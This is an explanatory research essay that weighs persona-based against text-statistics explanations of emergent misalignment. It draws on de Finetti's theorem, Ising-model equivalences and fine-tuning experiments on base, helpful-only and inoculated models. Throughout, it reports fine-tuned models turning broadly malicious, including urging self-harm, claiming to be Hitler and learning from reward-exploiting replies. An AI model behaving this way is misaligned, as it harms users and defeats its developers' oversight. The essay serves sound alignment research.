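The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a general result about when a hidden variable can be read off from observable regularities. Call a sequence of yes-or-no observations *exchangeable* if reordering it never changes its probability. De Finetti's theorem states that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of sequences of independent draws: there is some hidden rate $\theta$, and once $\theta$ is fixed the observations are like tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\theta$. In symbols, if $k$ of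 the first $n$ observations are "yes", then

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int \theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\mu(\theta),$$

where $\mu$ describes how the rates are distributed.

Suppose each author in the example wrote an endless run of code samples. A statistician who assumed only that the order of the samples in each run was irrelevant would have to treat the runs as a mixture. With enough runs, the statistician would find three rates, 0.01, 0.30 and 0.60, in 90, 8 and 2 percent of the runs respectively. This would recover the persona description without assuming personas at the start. That is encouraging for a persona theorist, because a predictor that learns such regularities perfectly must behave as if it inferred a hidden variable.

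However, the theorem gives only the rate at which an author writes insecure code, not what kind of person the author is. It does not imply that authors with a rate of 0.60 are malicious, and it treats two very different kinds of author as one if they write insecure code equally often. It also does not imply that a system with the right probabilities stores $\theta$ internally.

The theorem's conditions also fit language badly. Word order matters a great deal within a sentence, so the words aren't exchangeable. Shuffled fine-tuning examples are closer to exchangeable, but there are finitely many of them, and the theorem can fail for finite sequences. If someone draws both balls from a bag that holds one red and one black, either order is equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. But a red first ball guarantees a black second one, which a hidden rate can't explain because it can only make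 draws resemble each other.

### The same dispute in psychology

Psychologists have long had a version of this argument about people. Someone who sleeps badly often also lacks energy and has low self-esteem, and the traditional explanation is that a latent variable, depression, causes all three. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) develops the alternative that the symptoms affect one another directly, as when sleeping badly makes someone tired. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes the same hypothesis for mental abilities, which would then occur together because they affect one another, without a general intelligence causing them.

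The two pictures can be the same model. Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, begin with a network from the physics of magnets, the Curie–Weiss model, in which every item is linked to every other with equal strength. Let each $x_i$ be $+1$ or $-1$, for a symptom that is present or absent, and let $\delta_i$ be its own tendency to be present. With the strength of the links set to one,

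$$p(x) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_i \delta_i x_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\sum_i x_i\bigr)^2\Bigr).$$

The square contains all the links, because multiplying it out produces every product $x_i x_j$. The mathematician Mark Kac noticed that an integral can replace the exponential of a square. With $s = \sum_i x_i$,

$$e^{s^2/2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \int e^{s\theta - \theta^2/2}\,d\theta.$$

After the substitution the square is gone, and $s$ appears only as a plain sum:

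$$p(x) \propto \int e^{-\theta^2/2} \prod_i e^{x_i(\delta_i + \theta)}\,d\theta.$$

Once $\theta$ is fixed, the items are independent. This is the Rasch model, which psychologists use for tests. In a test, $\theta$ is a person's ability, $\delta_i$ is the easiness of question $i$, and right answers are correlated only because they all depend on ability. So ten traits that are all linked to each other equally strongly can have the same joint distribution as ten traits that depend on one hidden variable.

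The result extends to the Ising model, in which each pair of items has its own link strength. Kruis and Maris split the table of link strengths into independent patterns (its eigenvectors) and apply Kac's trick to each, which gives one latent variable for each pattern with non-zero weight. They add a third reading, in which items that neither share a cause nor influence each other become correlated because someone selects cases by a joint effect of the items. For a language model, this selection could come from a filter that decided which web pages entered the corpus.

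The causal interpretation is therefore an addition to the mathematics. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* points out that the common-cause interpretation of a latent-variable model is a sensible reason to use the model but is not part of its statistical axioms.

It would be easy to carry too much of this over to language models. The equivalence holds under specific conditions, as *Inverse generalised spin models of answers to questionnaires* (2026) stresses, and the standard Ising model handles only binary items. The latent variable also needs a particular distribution, as the derivation in *Bayesian inference for low-rank Ising networks* makes clear. In the simple case above it is

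$$f(\theta) \propto e^{-\theta^2/2} \prod_i \bigl(e^{\theta + \delta_i} + e^{-\theta - \delta_i}\bigr),$$

and the product runs over the items, so adding a question to the test changes the distribution of ability among the people who take it. That is a strange property for a real ability to have, and it would be just as strange for a population of authors. The careful, careless and malicious authors do not follow such a distribution. This is why the better pairwise model, which is a small Ising model, gave 33% where the mixture gave 25%.

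### Fine-tuning as a rough Bayesian update

In the invented corpus, each insecure sample doubles the odds that the author is malicious rather than careless. After the 6,000 examples in the original insecure-code dataset, exact updating would leave no measurable doubt that the author was malicious. The GPT-4o that Betley and colleagues trained gave misaligned answers to the eight selected questions 20% of the time. This figure does not refute Bayesian updating, because malicious authors might misbehave in only a fifth of their answers. But fine-tuning also responds to a second pass through the same examples and to a larger step size, though neither adds evidence about the author.

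A more basic difference is that training can change the characters as well as their shares. For a model that really was a mixture, the direction in which training on a text $d$ pushes the weights would be

$$\nabla \log p(d) = \sum_c p(c \mid d)\,\bigl[\nabla \log p(c) + \nabla \log p(d \mid c)\bigr].$$

The first term in the brackets changes how common each character is, as in the Bayesian picture. The second makes each character more likely to write texts like $d$. If the second term accounted for the whole change, the careful author would learn to write insecure code but stay careful about everything else, and there would be no emergent misalignment.

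Even the first term does not follow Bayes' rule closely. Suppose a network stores a score for each author and turns the scores into shares by exponentiating and rescaling them. The push on each score is then the author's share after the evidence minus the share before it. For one insecure sample, this is 0.45 for the careless author and 0.25 for the malicious one, so a small training step favours the careless author over the malicious one, while Bayes' rule does the opposite. Although the shares would change differently along the way, the malicious author would still win with enough training, since that author predicts insecure code best.

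Fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to simulate characters. Costa and Vicente propose that emergent misalignment combines a reweighting of personas with "persona-model collapse", a loss of the capacity to simulate different characters, keep them distinct and keep them consistent. They had models answer questionnaires as various personas before and after harmful fine-tuning. They interpret the results as a coarsening, in which models express personas in a more binary way, and a change in $p(c)$ alone would not cause this.

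Some evidence suggests that the Bayesian picture is still roughly right. Marks and colleagues cite work in which prompting and training shifted a model's activations along the same directions for traits such as "evil" or sycophancy. Because a model conditions on its prompt as evidence, they think the changes from training can be regarded as conditioning too.

### An argument about hindsight

The persona account is flexible enough to raise the suspicion that it would have fitted any result, and a commenter on the persona selection essay makes this objection. If emergent misalignment did not exist, the commenter argues, persona theorists could have said that secure code is hard to write, that most people who write insecure code are decent but uneducated in security, and that a model trained on insecure code will naturally stay decent too. The commenter would rather see persona theorists make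 surprising predictions in advance.

Marks replies that the training data do not look like ordinary mistakes. By his estimate, about a sixth of the examples give everyone full access to a file when the user hasn't asked for that. He picked another example at random from the rest. It is code for a medical app, and it loads patients' insurance details with a Python function whose documentation has a prominent warning against using it on untrusted data. He would not have taken the absence of emergent misalignment as strong evidence against the persona account, but he thinks it would have been "insane" to count it as evidence for that account.

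The commenter still disagrees, arguing that programmers write careless code of this kind every day, and some open up file permissions just to make an error message go away. On this view, careless engineers vastly outnumber competent attackers, so the probability of malice given insecure code is tiny, and the persona account should predict a model that is harmless 99% of the time. Emergent misalignment would then be evidence against the persona account, since it would imply that the probability of malice is close to one. Marks answers that the relevant comparison is with the starting model. Malicious behaviour is still quite rare after fine-tuning, and the claim is only that fine-tuning makes it more common.

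In the invented example, the commenter is right that an insecure sample is more likely to come from a careless author (53%) than from a malicious one (27%). Marks writes at one point that both sides agree malice is more probable than not given insecure code. The commenter had just denied this, and it is false in the example, but Marks's argument doesn't depend on it. Malicious answers become twelve times as common after one insecure sample, even though its author is probably not malicious. This increase requires only that malicious authors write such code more often than the average author does, however few malicious authors there are. Emergent misalignment therefore does not imply a probability of malice near one. A model that is harmless 99% of the time might not have changed at all, because the starting model in the example is harmless 98.9% of the time.

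The commenter's objection is stronger if we are unsure how often each kind of author writes this code. Suppose the two probabilities are swapped, so that careless authors write it with probability 0.60 and malicious ones with probability 0.30. One sample still raises malicious answers, to 4.9%, but by the fourth they have dropped below the original 1.1%, and with more samples they fall towards 0.2%, the rate of a careless author. Over a long fine-tune, the persona account therefore predicts more malice or less depending on which kind of author is likelier to write this particular code, and the number of careless programmers hardly matters. The important question is then whether the examples look accidental. People could settle that without fine-tuning anything, for instance by having programmers judge the examples blind, but the charge of hindsight stands unless they do so beforehand.

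The history of the finding gives persona accounts little support. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that Betley and colleagues surveyed experts before publishing, and that the experts found the result highly unexpected, although persona accounts had been circulating since 2022. Marks says that emergent misalignment helped persuade him and many others of the persona view. He therefore didn't pick it as a convenient example for a view he already held, but an observation that helped produce a theory can't independently test it. He also cites a finding that a model trained to use archaic bird names began to answer as if it were the nineteenth century, giving the number of US states as 38. The commenter admits that this finding is harder to explain both ways.

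In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing a prediction that could have failed. They trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to be helpful without any safety training, then fine-tuned it on replies that another model had rewritten to follow one of four sets of principles: consequentialist, Kantian, virtue-ethical, or subordinate to humans. In some versions, all the safety examples came from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts, but the models still became safer in general. These models also tended to endorse moral statements that fit their principles. The consequentialist one, for example, agreed significantly more with consequentialist statements than with duty-based ones.

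Moral philosophy establishes in advance which answers to expect from a consequentialist, which leaves less room for explaining the results after the fact. However, the experiment does not favour personas over text statistics. Replies rewritten on consequentialist principles contain consequentialist phrases and reasons, so a model that learned to make related text more likely would also endorse consequentialist statements.

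### What can differ when the outputs agree

Equivalent accounts may still differ in how much work it takes to derive a prediction from them. To describe 20 yes-or-no behaviours, a mixture of three characters needs 62 numbers, two for the characters' shares of the mixture and 20 for each character's habits. A pairwise network needs 210, and a complete table of joint probabilities needs 1,048,575. The mixture is therefore the easiest of the three to prove wrong, since evidence about one behaviour fixes what it predicts for the other 19. It is also the easiest to use, because someone who wants to know how a fine-tuned model will behave can ask what sort of person would have written the training data. The table doesn't allow this. The mixture's advantage shrinks if the persona theorist keeps adding characters to fit each new result.

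The second place to look for evidence is inside the network. A network with one speaker variable and a network with many separate links could produce identical outputs, but researchers can examine the internal structure directly, whereas psychologists mostly have to infer a latent variable from answers to questionnaires. This search could be biased, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. Features left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features that post-training builds from scratch, in which case researchers will mostly find features that support the persona account.

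Interventions distinguish the accounts better than observation does. *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (2026) contrasts models in which a latent variable causes the responses with models in which the responses affect each other. Suppose a pill cures a patient's insomnia and has no other direct effect. The patient's self-esteem should stay the same if depression causes all the symptoms, but improve if the symptoms affect each other. Both models could fit questionnaires collected before the treatment perfectly, so we could not use those questionnaires to predict which will happen.

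*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports an intervention of this kind on a language model. The paper's "inference" account matches the author-inference persona account. The researchers found a small set of activation directions that were already present in the starting model and shared by four unrelated domains of training data. When they removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing them from the weight updates instead made almost no difference (26.6%). Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misalignment in proportion to the amount added, up to 45.4%.

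This fits a single shared variable much better than many independent links, because blocking one small set of directions should have left most of those links working. The shared variable might still be general harmfulness rather than a kind of author, since either would respond to both interventions in the same way.

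## Fine-tuning base models on insecure code

That experiment started from an instruction-tuned model, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* leaves open whether the shared directions come from pre-training or post-training. Repeating the original experiment on a base model would test more directly whether emergent misalignment needs post-training.

Soon after the first preprint, Betley's team posted *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a list of research ideas that includes the question of whether post-training somehow causes the effect. A commenter on the post suggested that an aligned model has an intricate understanding of human values but only a simple directive to act on it. Fine-tuning on insecure code, the commenter argued, reverses that directive because "do bad things" is easier to learn than one particular bad thing. A base model has no such directive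 to reverse. In a 2025 talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans mentions a related suspicion called the "Waluigi effect", the idea that training a model to play a good character also makes the character's opposite easier to bring out.

### Questions inside a web application

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Alibaba's base model for code, on the 6,000 insecure examples and, separately, on the same 6,000 requests with secure replies. They did the same with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had made by post-training that base model. Comparing the four resulting models separates the effect of the insecure code from the effect of post-training.

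The team had anticipated that it might be hard to get anything but Python from a base model fine-tuned on thousands of Python programs. The fine-tuned model did answer every question with code, including questions about husbands and dinner parties. Evans attributes this to base models following the training data more closely.

The team therefore turned the eight questions into programming tasks. In each one, the model had to complete a small application in Flask, a Python library for building websites, and include its answer to the question in the code. For the question from a bored user, for example, the model had to fill in a variable called BOREDOM_RESPONSE.

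This created a new problem, because a model trained on insecure code tends to put insecure code into otherwise harmless answers. Asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it might list benign plans along with a command that deletes every file on the computer. The judge model usually rated such answers as coherent and misaligned, even though they only repeated what the fine-tuning taught. To remove these cases, the team raised the minimum coherence score from 50 to 95. They then confirmed by hand that the remaining misaligned answers usually contained something bad besides insecure code.

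The higher threshold is an indirect remedy because the judge's instructions for scoring coherence do not mention code. The filter catches a stray command only if it makes the answer look slightly muddled. If the remaining answers were only "usually" of the right kind, some of the wrong kind got through.

Base models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, and base models trained on secure code did not. The paper shows the rates for each question in a bar chart but doesn't give the numbers in the text or supplement. In the same Flask setting, base models trained on insecure code were misaligned more often than Instruct models trained on it. Betley and colleagues warn against relying on the absolute rates because insecure code and emergent misalignment are hard to tell apart in this setting. Their example is a script that pops up an invitation to join a cult, which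 is both a security hole and a sinister message to the user.

### Whether Flask explains the result

In the *Peer Review File*, a referee objects that the Flask setting is too similar to the training data to support a claim of emergent misalignment. The team concedes the similarity, since both involve requests for code, but replies that many of the answers are unrelated to security holes. One completed application tells the bored user that they have a 66% chance of dying within the next 100 hours, and another tells them to hurt themselves.

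This reply works better for the content of the answers than for the rates of misalignment. The training replies were bare code, and the team had filtered out anything that mentioned security, so the model did not copy threats from them. But the Instruct model is misaligned more often inside Flask than outside it, and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that its rate in ordinary conversation is only about 6% after insecure-code training. It therefore makes little sense to compare a rate from Flask with GPT-4o's 20%, which comes from plain questions.

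The secure-code models rule out the simplest alternative, that a Flask template makes any fine-tuned base model write nasty things. The published chart lacks two other comparisons, one of which is the base model before any fine-tuning. Because that model learned from internet text, it might sometimes fill in a joke application with something unpleasant. If training on secure code reduced that tendency, part of the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code models would be due to the secure code. This would be easy to check, because a base model can continue a Flask file without fine-tuning.

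The experiment also lacks a control in which the user asks for insecure code, say for a class on security. Training GPT-4o on the same code with such requests did not make it broadly misaligned, which is a main reason to think the model responds to apparent intent. Without this control, the experiment shows that insecure code makes a base model broadly misaligned, but not whether apparent intent matters to a base model too.

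The finding that base models end up worse than Instruct models is also somewhat uncertain. The supplement gives the coherence threshold of 95 for base models only. If the team used a threshold of 50 for the Instruct models, it filtered the two sets of bars differently, and it is hard to say which way this would bias the comparison. Betley and colleagues leave to future work whether the difference holds for other models and contexts.

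The referee also asked for more base models, but the published paper still has only one. Follow-up studies tend to start from post-trained models. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives as its reason that these models better represent what companies deploy. Even *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which compares four models with different pre-training data, applies the narrow fine-tuning after post-training.

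A positive result in one base model shows that the effect can occur without post-training, but not how common this is. Emergent misalignment does not appear consistently across models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found a significant effect on both random seeds in only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. Failing to find the effect in another base model would therefore not be very surprising, and would not invalidate the positive result.

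### Assistants and numbered users

*Emergent Misalignment*, the slides for a 2025 conference talk by Betley, Tan and colleagues, also compares two chat templates. A chat template is the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins. One template labels the speakers "User" and "Assistant", and the other labels them "User_1" and "User_2".

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, User_1 and User_2 | Misaligned answers, User and Assistant |
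|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Insecure code | 5.6% | 58.2% |

The slides describe these as results for base models but do not name the model. It is probably Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the only base model in the *Nature* paper. Betley and colleagues explain on the accompanying poster that they varied the template during fine-tuning. They do not specify which labels they used in the test questions, but the slides mention a template that uses "User_2" for the model, which suggests that they tested each model with the labels from its own fine-tuning.

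The missing detail affects what the 5.6% means. If the team questioned each model using the speaker labels from its training, then bad code from User_2 had little effect on User_2's answers, while bad code from the Assistant had a large effect on the Assistant's. But if the team questioned every model as the Assistant, the 5.6% measures how much training on one speaker's bad code affects another speaker's answers. Such a low rate would then be fairly good evidence that the model had learned something about a particular speaker.

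On either reading, the label alone does not make the answers misaligned, since it has little effect after secure code. The effect of insecure code also depends on the label. Compared with secure code, insecure code multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by about 3.7 for the numbered users and by about 52 for User and Assistant. After secure code, the User and Assistant labels multiplied the odds by about 1.7. If they had done the same after insecure code, the rate for insecure code from an Assistant would have been about 9%, but it was 58%.

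Author inference can explain this gap. A vulnerability in code from User_2 is weak evidence of malice, because anyone on a forum might post sloppy code. It is much stronger evidence when an assistant slips it into code for a trusting novice. But this explanation is after the fact, and the author-inference account did not predict the size of the gap.

A text-statistics account in which each feature contributes separately would predict something like the 9%, so it fits the results poorly. An account based on closeness in representation can fit them better. The test questions resemble what people ask chatbots, so they may lie nearer to training examples with an Assistant in them, and the word "Assistant" may often occur near stories about hostile AI in the corpus. Ruling this out would require a label that is as common around chatbots as "Assistant" but implies a different kind of speaker. The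 table has no error bars, so the rise from 1.6% to 5.6% may be chance, but the jump to 58% is too big to be chance in any reasonable sample.

### Models without safety training

Wang and colleagues tested a different kind of starting model, the "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o. To make it, OpenAI post-trained a model on data without safety-related queries and refusals, then trained it against a reward model to answer every query. Fine-tuning on wrong advice made the helpful-only model about as misaligned as it made the ordinary GPT-4o.

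The model already scored 7% on the misalignment measure before the narrow fine-tuning, because it behaved badly in a few areas, for example by suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. It misbehaved across the range of questions only after the fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Wang and colleagues rewarded versions of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for giving incorrect answers, and the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suspect that the starting model's behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers, rather than from answers someone else has written, as in ordinary fine-tuning. A model that more readily produces malicious answers will have more of them rewarded.

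In the second round of review, the referee of the *Nature* paper argued that emergent misalignment was unsurprising, because earlier work had found a single direction in activation space that controls refusals. The referee reasoned that a narrow dataset could shift this direction and so undo refusals everywhere. Betley and colleagues answered that refusing a harmful request differs from volunteering harm to an innocent user. The helpful-only model is further evidence against the referee's argument, because its developers had left refusals out of its training and it still became misaligned.

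A helpful-only model is still an assistant. Its developers trained it to respond helpfully to a user's requests in its own turn, which is most of what post-training does. They left out the Assistant's habit of refusing harmful requests but kept the rest of the character. The result is therefore compatible with the assistant-dependent account, because the model still had a trained identity for the wrong advice to corrupt.

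Betley and colleagues say their base-model and helpful-only results rule out the hypothesis that emergent misalignment is due solely to safety training. The helpful-only result would have been enough for that, but only the base-model result bears on whether the effect requires any post-training at all.

### What base-model misalignment rules out

The assistant-dependent account predicts little or no broad misalignment in a base model, which means a rate near that of the secure-code models. Although the exact rates are uncertain, this prediction failed, because the base model was if anything more misaligned than its post-trained counterpart.

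The experiment shows that the effect does not require post-training, but post-training could still cause it in some models. Perhaps insecure code acts on the trained Assistant in GPT-4o and on something else in a base model, which would save part of the account. But the answers show no sign of this. Betley and colleagues note that the base model's misaligned answers often resemble those of post-trained models, for instance about dinner parties and ruling the world. Since the behaviour is so similar, a proposal of two mechanisms would need some evidence for the second.

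The author-inference account predicts the effect. A base model has learned about malicious authors from its corpus, and fine-tuning on code that secretly harms the person who asked for it should make such an author more likely. Post-training concentrates the distribution of speakers on one well-behaved character, so a malicious author starts out less likely in a post-trained model. This might explain why the base model changes more, but the explanation is easy to construct after seeing the result and deserves little weight until someone confirms the difference on other models.

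Both text-statistics accounts also predict the effect. On the restricted account, the links between insecure code and toxic language form during pre-training, and strengthening one feature also strengthens neighbouring ones, whether or not the model has ever played an assistant. On the unrestricted account, a base model has learned the regularities in its corpus, and post-training adds comparatively little text.

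A null result would have been a problem for author inference and for both text-statistics accounts. All three attribute the effect to something a model learns from its corpus, so their defenders would have had to explain why it appears only after post-training. They could have argued that a model that answers everything in Python is hard to examine, but that argument would have worked equally well for each account.

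A result changes the odds between two accounts by the ratio of its probabilities under each. Suppose base-model misalignment had a probability of 90% under both author inference and restricted text statistics, and 10% under the assistant-dependent account. Observing it would lower the odds of the assistant-dependent account relative to each of the others by a factor of nine, and leave the odds between those two unchanged. The result would therefore be evidence against the assistant-dependent account but not against persona explanations in general, since author inference is also a persona explanation and makes the result as likely as restricted text statistics does.

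Evans reported the base-model result in the talk and saw no conflict with a persona explanation. An aligned assistant would rarely write insecure code and a malicious one would write it more often, so Evans imagines that each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious. Nothing in the examples counteracts this, which is why the change is not limited to code. In a base model, "the assistant" can only mean the speaker in that role in the fine-tuning data, and the explanation works equally well for that speaker.

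### Chatbot text in the corpus

The conclusion about the assistant-dependent account assumes that a base model has no assistant identity, which is doubtful for recent base models. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in November 2024, two years after ChatGPT, when the web already contained a lot of chatbot output. A model that has learned to predict such transcripts can probably imitate an AI assistant fairly well. The activations of base models also contain a version of the direction that separates the Assistant from other characters.

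A defender could therefore amend the account to say that broad generalization depends on an assistant identity, however the model acquired it. The base-model result does not refute this version. But it treats the Assistant as one of the speakers the model learned from text, which makes the account a special case of author inference. Its only distinct prediction is that the effect should be confined to speakers the model takes for AI assistants. The results by speaker label fit this prediction quite well, with 58% for the Assistant and under 6% for User_2. The small rise for User_2 counts against the amended account if the rise is real and the team did question that model as User_2.

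Chatbot text might also strengthen the effect. A model trained on thousands of transcripts of dependable assistants will assign a very low probability to an assistant writing an undisclosed vulnerability. Output from chatbots that people deliberately provoked into playing villains and then posted online is the one kind of text in the corpus that would raise this probability. The corpora of newer base models can also include papers and posts about emergent misalignment itself, including reports that assistants trained on insecure code go on to recommend hitmen, which complicates the test. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B came out before the first preprint on emergent misalignment, so in this respect it is a better test than any newer base model.

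Fine-tuning a base model that had seen no chatbot text would settle whether the effect needs a concept of an AI assistant. *Introducing talkie* describes one such model, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, also offers a modern base model with the same architecture and the same amount of training computation. Researchers could fine-tune both on wrong medical or household advice in the style of the period and then ask them about unrelated matters.

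Researchers would need to start from the base version, because the chat version was trained on etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias and then with feedback from a modern AI. Its makers admit, in a passage that the programmer Willison quotes, that a smaller version spoke in listicles after this last stage. Willison also points out that later text can slip into the corpus by accident. Even a corpus with no later text would contain depictions of hostile machines, since Karel Čapek's play about a robot uprising was available in English by 1923.

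If the 1930 model became broadly malicious, both the original assistant account and the amended one would fail. If it did not, testing the modern twin would show whether models of this size and training can become broadly malicious. A difference between the twins would not prove that chatbots were the cause, because the modern corpus also contains forums, software and a century of other writing. A model trained on web text from before November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, would make a closer comparison. None of these outcomes would help to choose between author inference and text statistics, because quacks, poisoners and what they said were all in print well before 1931.

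## Changing who seems to be speaking

To distinguish author inference from text statistics, an experiment must vary the apparent writer while holding the text fixed. Researchers can approximate this by keeping the replies that a model learns to produce and changing what those replies imply about their writer. This change should affect how far the bad behaviour spreads if fine-tuning works by selecting a kind of speaker, but it should matter much less if fine-tuning works by making insecure code and closely associated text more likely.

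### Insecure code for a class

Betley and colleagues did this in their educational control, where the user asks for the insecure code and gives an innocent reason, such as teaching a class. GPT-4o did not become broadly misaligned after training on these examples, so they hypothesize that the effect depends on the assistant's perceived intent as well as on what it writes.

Author inference predicts this. In the invented corpus of careful, careless and malicious authors, one unrequested sample of insecure code raises the probability of a malicious answer from 1.1% to 13.5%. But if all three kinds of author write insecure code 95% of the time when a teacher asks for it, a requested sample fits each kind equally well, so their shares don't change and the probability of a malicious answer stays at 1.1%.

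Gradient spillover has more trouble. In the equation of Minegishi and colleagues, the change in a toxic feature depends on its angle to the insecure-code feature and on how hard training pushes the latter, and the user's reason for asking does not appear. A defender can answer that the request makes insecure code likely in advance, which leaves training little to do. If $s$ is the score that a network gives to a reply and $p$ is the resulting probability, then

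$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial s} = 1 - p.$$

In the invented corpus, insecure code has a probability of 4.5% when nobody asks for it, so the push is 0.955. When the teacher asks for it, the push is 0.05, about a nineteenth as large.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) report evidence against this answer in *Inoculation Prompting*. When they gave coding tasks to models trained on the educational data, the models wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without the educational excuse. Training had therefore made insecure code about equally likely in both cases, but only the models trained without the excuse also became malicious.

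Author inference also has trouble explaining this finding. A model that had learned only that a decent assistant helps teachers should write secure code for everyone else. Training may have taught the careful author to write insecure code without changing the weight given to each author, which the gradient of a mixture allows. But Tan and colleagues also tested the educational models with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that read "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity". A small fraction of the answers became misaligned, while the original model showed no misalignment under the same prompt. If the educational context had made the insecure code innocent, mentioning a class again should not produce misaligned answers. The model seems instead to have learned some malice and associated it with mentions of classes.

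### Asking for the bad behaviour in advance

Inoculation prompting turns the educational control into a general method. It adds a request for the unwanted trait to the prompt during training and removes it at test time. Tan and colleagues put the request in the system prompt, while Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, mostly put it in the user's message. The two teams developed the idea independently, and Tan suggested the name that both papers use in their titles.

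Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on replies that exploit how a task is scored, and on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Each dataset made the model broadly misaligned. Adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example removed most of the misalignment, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it without the line. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that emergent misalignment in three models with 6.9 billion parameters fell from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%.

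The content of the prompt matters. Tan and colleagues compared the "malicious" line with three others on insecure code. A line describing a model whose code often has a subtle error also worked. A placebo with nearly the same wording but no mention of errors did not work, and neither did a meaningless string of characters.

On the author-inference account, the prompt already explains why this speaker behaves badly, so the replies give little evidence about the speaker who appears without the prompt. Tan and colleagues instead argue that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change everywhere. Their explanation applies to any predictor, whether or not it has a speaker variable.

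They also ran a version in which the prompt gets its meaning from earlier training. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Then they trained it further on German replies under the Alice prompt, and it still answered in Spanish under the Bob prompt. When they skipped the first stage, it answered in German under the Bob prompt too. The second stage was identical in both runs, so the difference came from what the model already associated with Alice. Knowledge about a speaker would explain this result, but a link between the word "Alice" and German text would explain it equally well.

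Other results are hard to explain by a change in who seems to be speaking. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to love owls. The share of answers naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from about 10% to 25%. Telling the model during training that it loved owls prevented the rise, but so did telling it that it hated them. Telling it that it loved birds in general did not. A speaker who hates owls would be a poor explanation for text written by a model that loves them. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model learns the prominence of the word "owl".

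They also report that the system prompt "You write secure code" can bring misalignment back in models inoculated on insecure code, which surprised them. (Their introduction gives the prompt as "You write insecure code", which would be less puzzling.)

### The request is also text

The text-statistics reply is that these experiments never hold the full text fixed. Researchers have also compared gradients on byte-identical code, but even then the words before the code differ when the request changes. On the web, vulnerable code in a lecture appears next to a patient explanation and a corrected version, while vulnerable code elsewhere appears closer to exploits, boasts and abuse. A model that had learned only which passages go together would therefore generalize differently from the two kinds of training data. "Perceived intent" would then be a name for the difference between the kinds of text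 that usually surround the code.

This is a good reply, but simple pairwise links don't fully support it. Suppose that a request for teaching material makes malice less likely, that insecure code makes it more likely, and that the two effects add up. Training on both together would strengthen the feature for insecure code. Ordinary conversation doesn't include the request that offset it, so the educational models should be malicious there. To avoid this prediction, the restricted account needs a separate feature for vulnerable code used as a teaching example, with its own links to other features. The more such combinations the account allows, the closer it comes to the unrestricted one.

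The second part of the reply, for which there is direct evidence, is that fine-tuning can tie a behaviour to any fixed feature of the training examples, so the behaviour seems to vanish when the feature is absent. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalization and looked for it in seven set-ups taken from the two inoculation papers. In the insecure-code set-up, an irrelevant system prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment, as did training with one bland system prompt and testing with another.

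Riché and Warncke then replaced the single inoculation prompt with many paraphrases, and the reduction in misalignment on insecure code disappeared. If an inoculation prompt works by excusing the speaker, many paraphrases should work as well as one prompt, so this result counts against author inference more than any other result in the inoculation literature. It is still not strong evidence, because they used weaker models and one training run per data point, and the "malicious" prompt that worked for Tan and colleagues had no effect on their insecure-code models to begin with. They conclude that conditionalization explains part of the published effects and genuine inoculation explains the rest, in proportions that depend on the set-up.

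Conditionalization alone cannot explain why the placebo failed on GPT-4.1, since the placebo was just as fixed as the prompts that worked. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* likewise finds that prompts describing the trait do better than placebos. It also finds that some protection remains when the inoculation prompt is present at test time. If the prompt had become only a trigger for the misalignment, restoring it should have brought all the misalignment back.

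Which prompts trigger a behavior is also informative, because the speaker a model portrays should depend on what the prompt means. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studies models that identify as Hitler after fine-tuning. During training, one inoculation prompt told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the twentieth century might. Without the prompt, no model claimed to be Hitler, but with it the rate was 90%. Paraphrases with the same meaning also produced high rates, while removing either "well-known" or "20th-century" from the sentence reduced the rate to zero, so in this case the behavior closely followed the prompt's meaning.

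*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark the context for bad behaviour. A prompt that negated the word often still brought out the behaviour, although the strength varied widely between training runs. A model that responds to nearby features of the text would react to the word even when it is negated, whereas a reader who is told that the special context does not apply should expect ordinary conduct.

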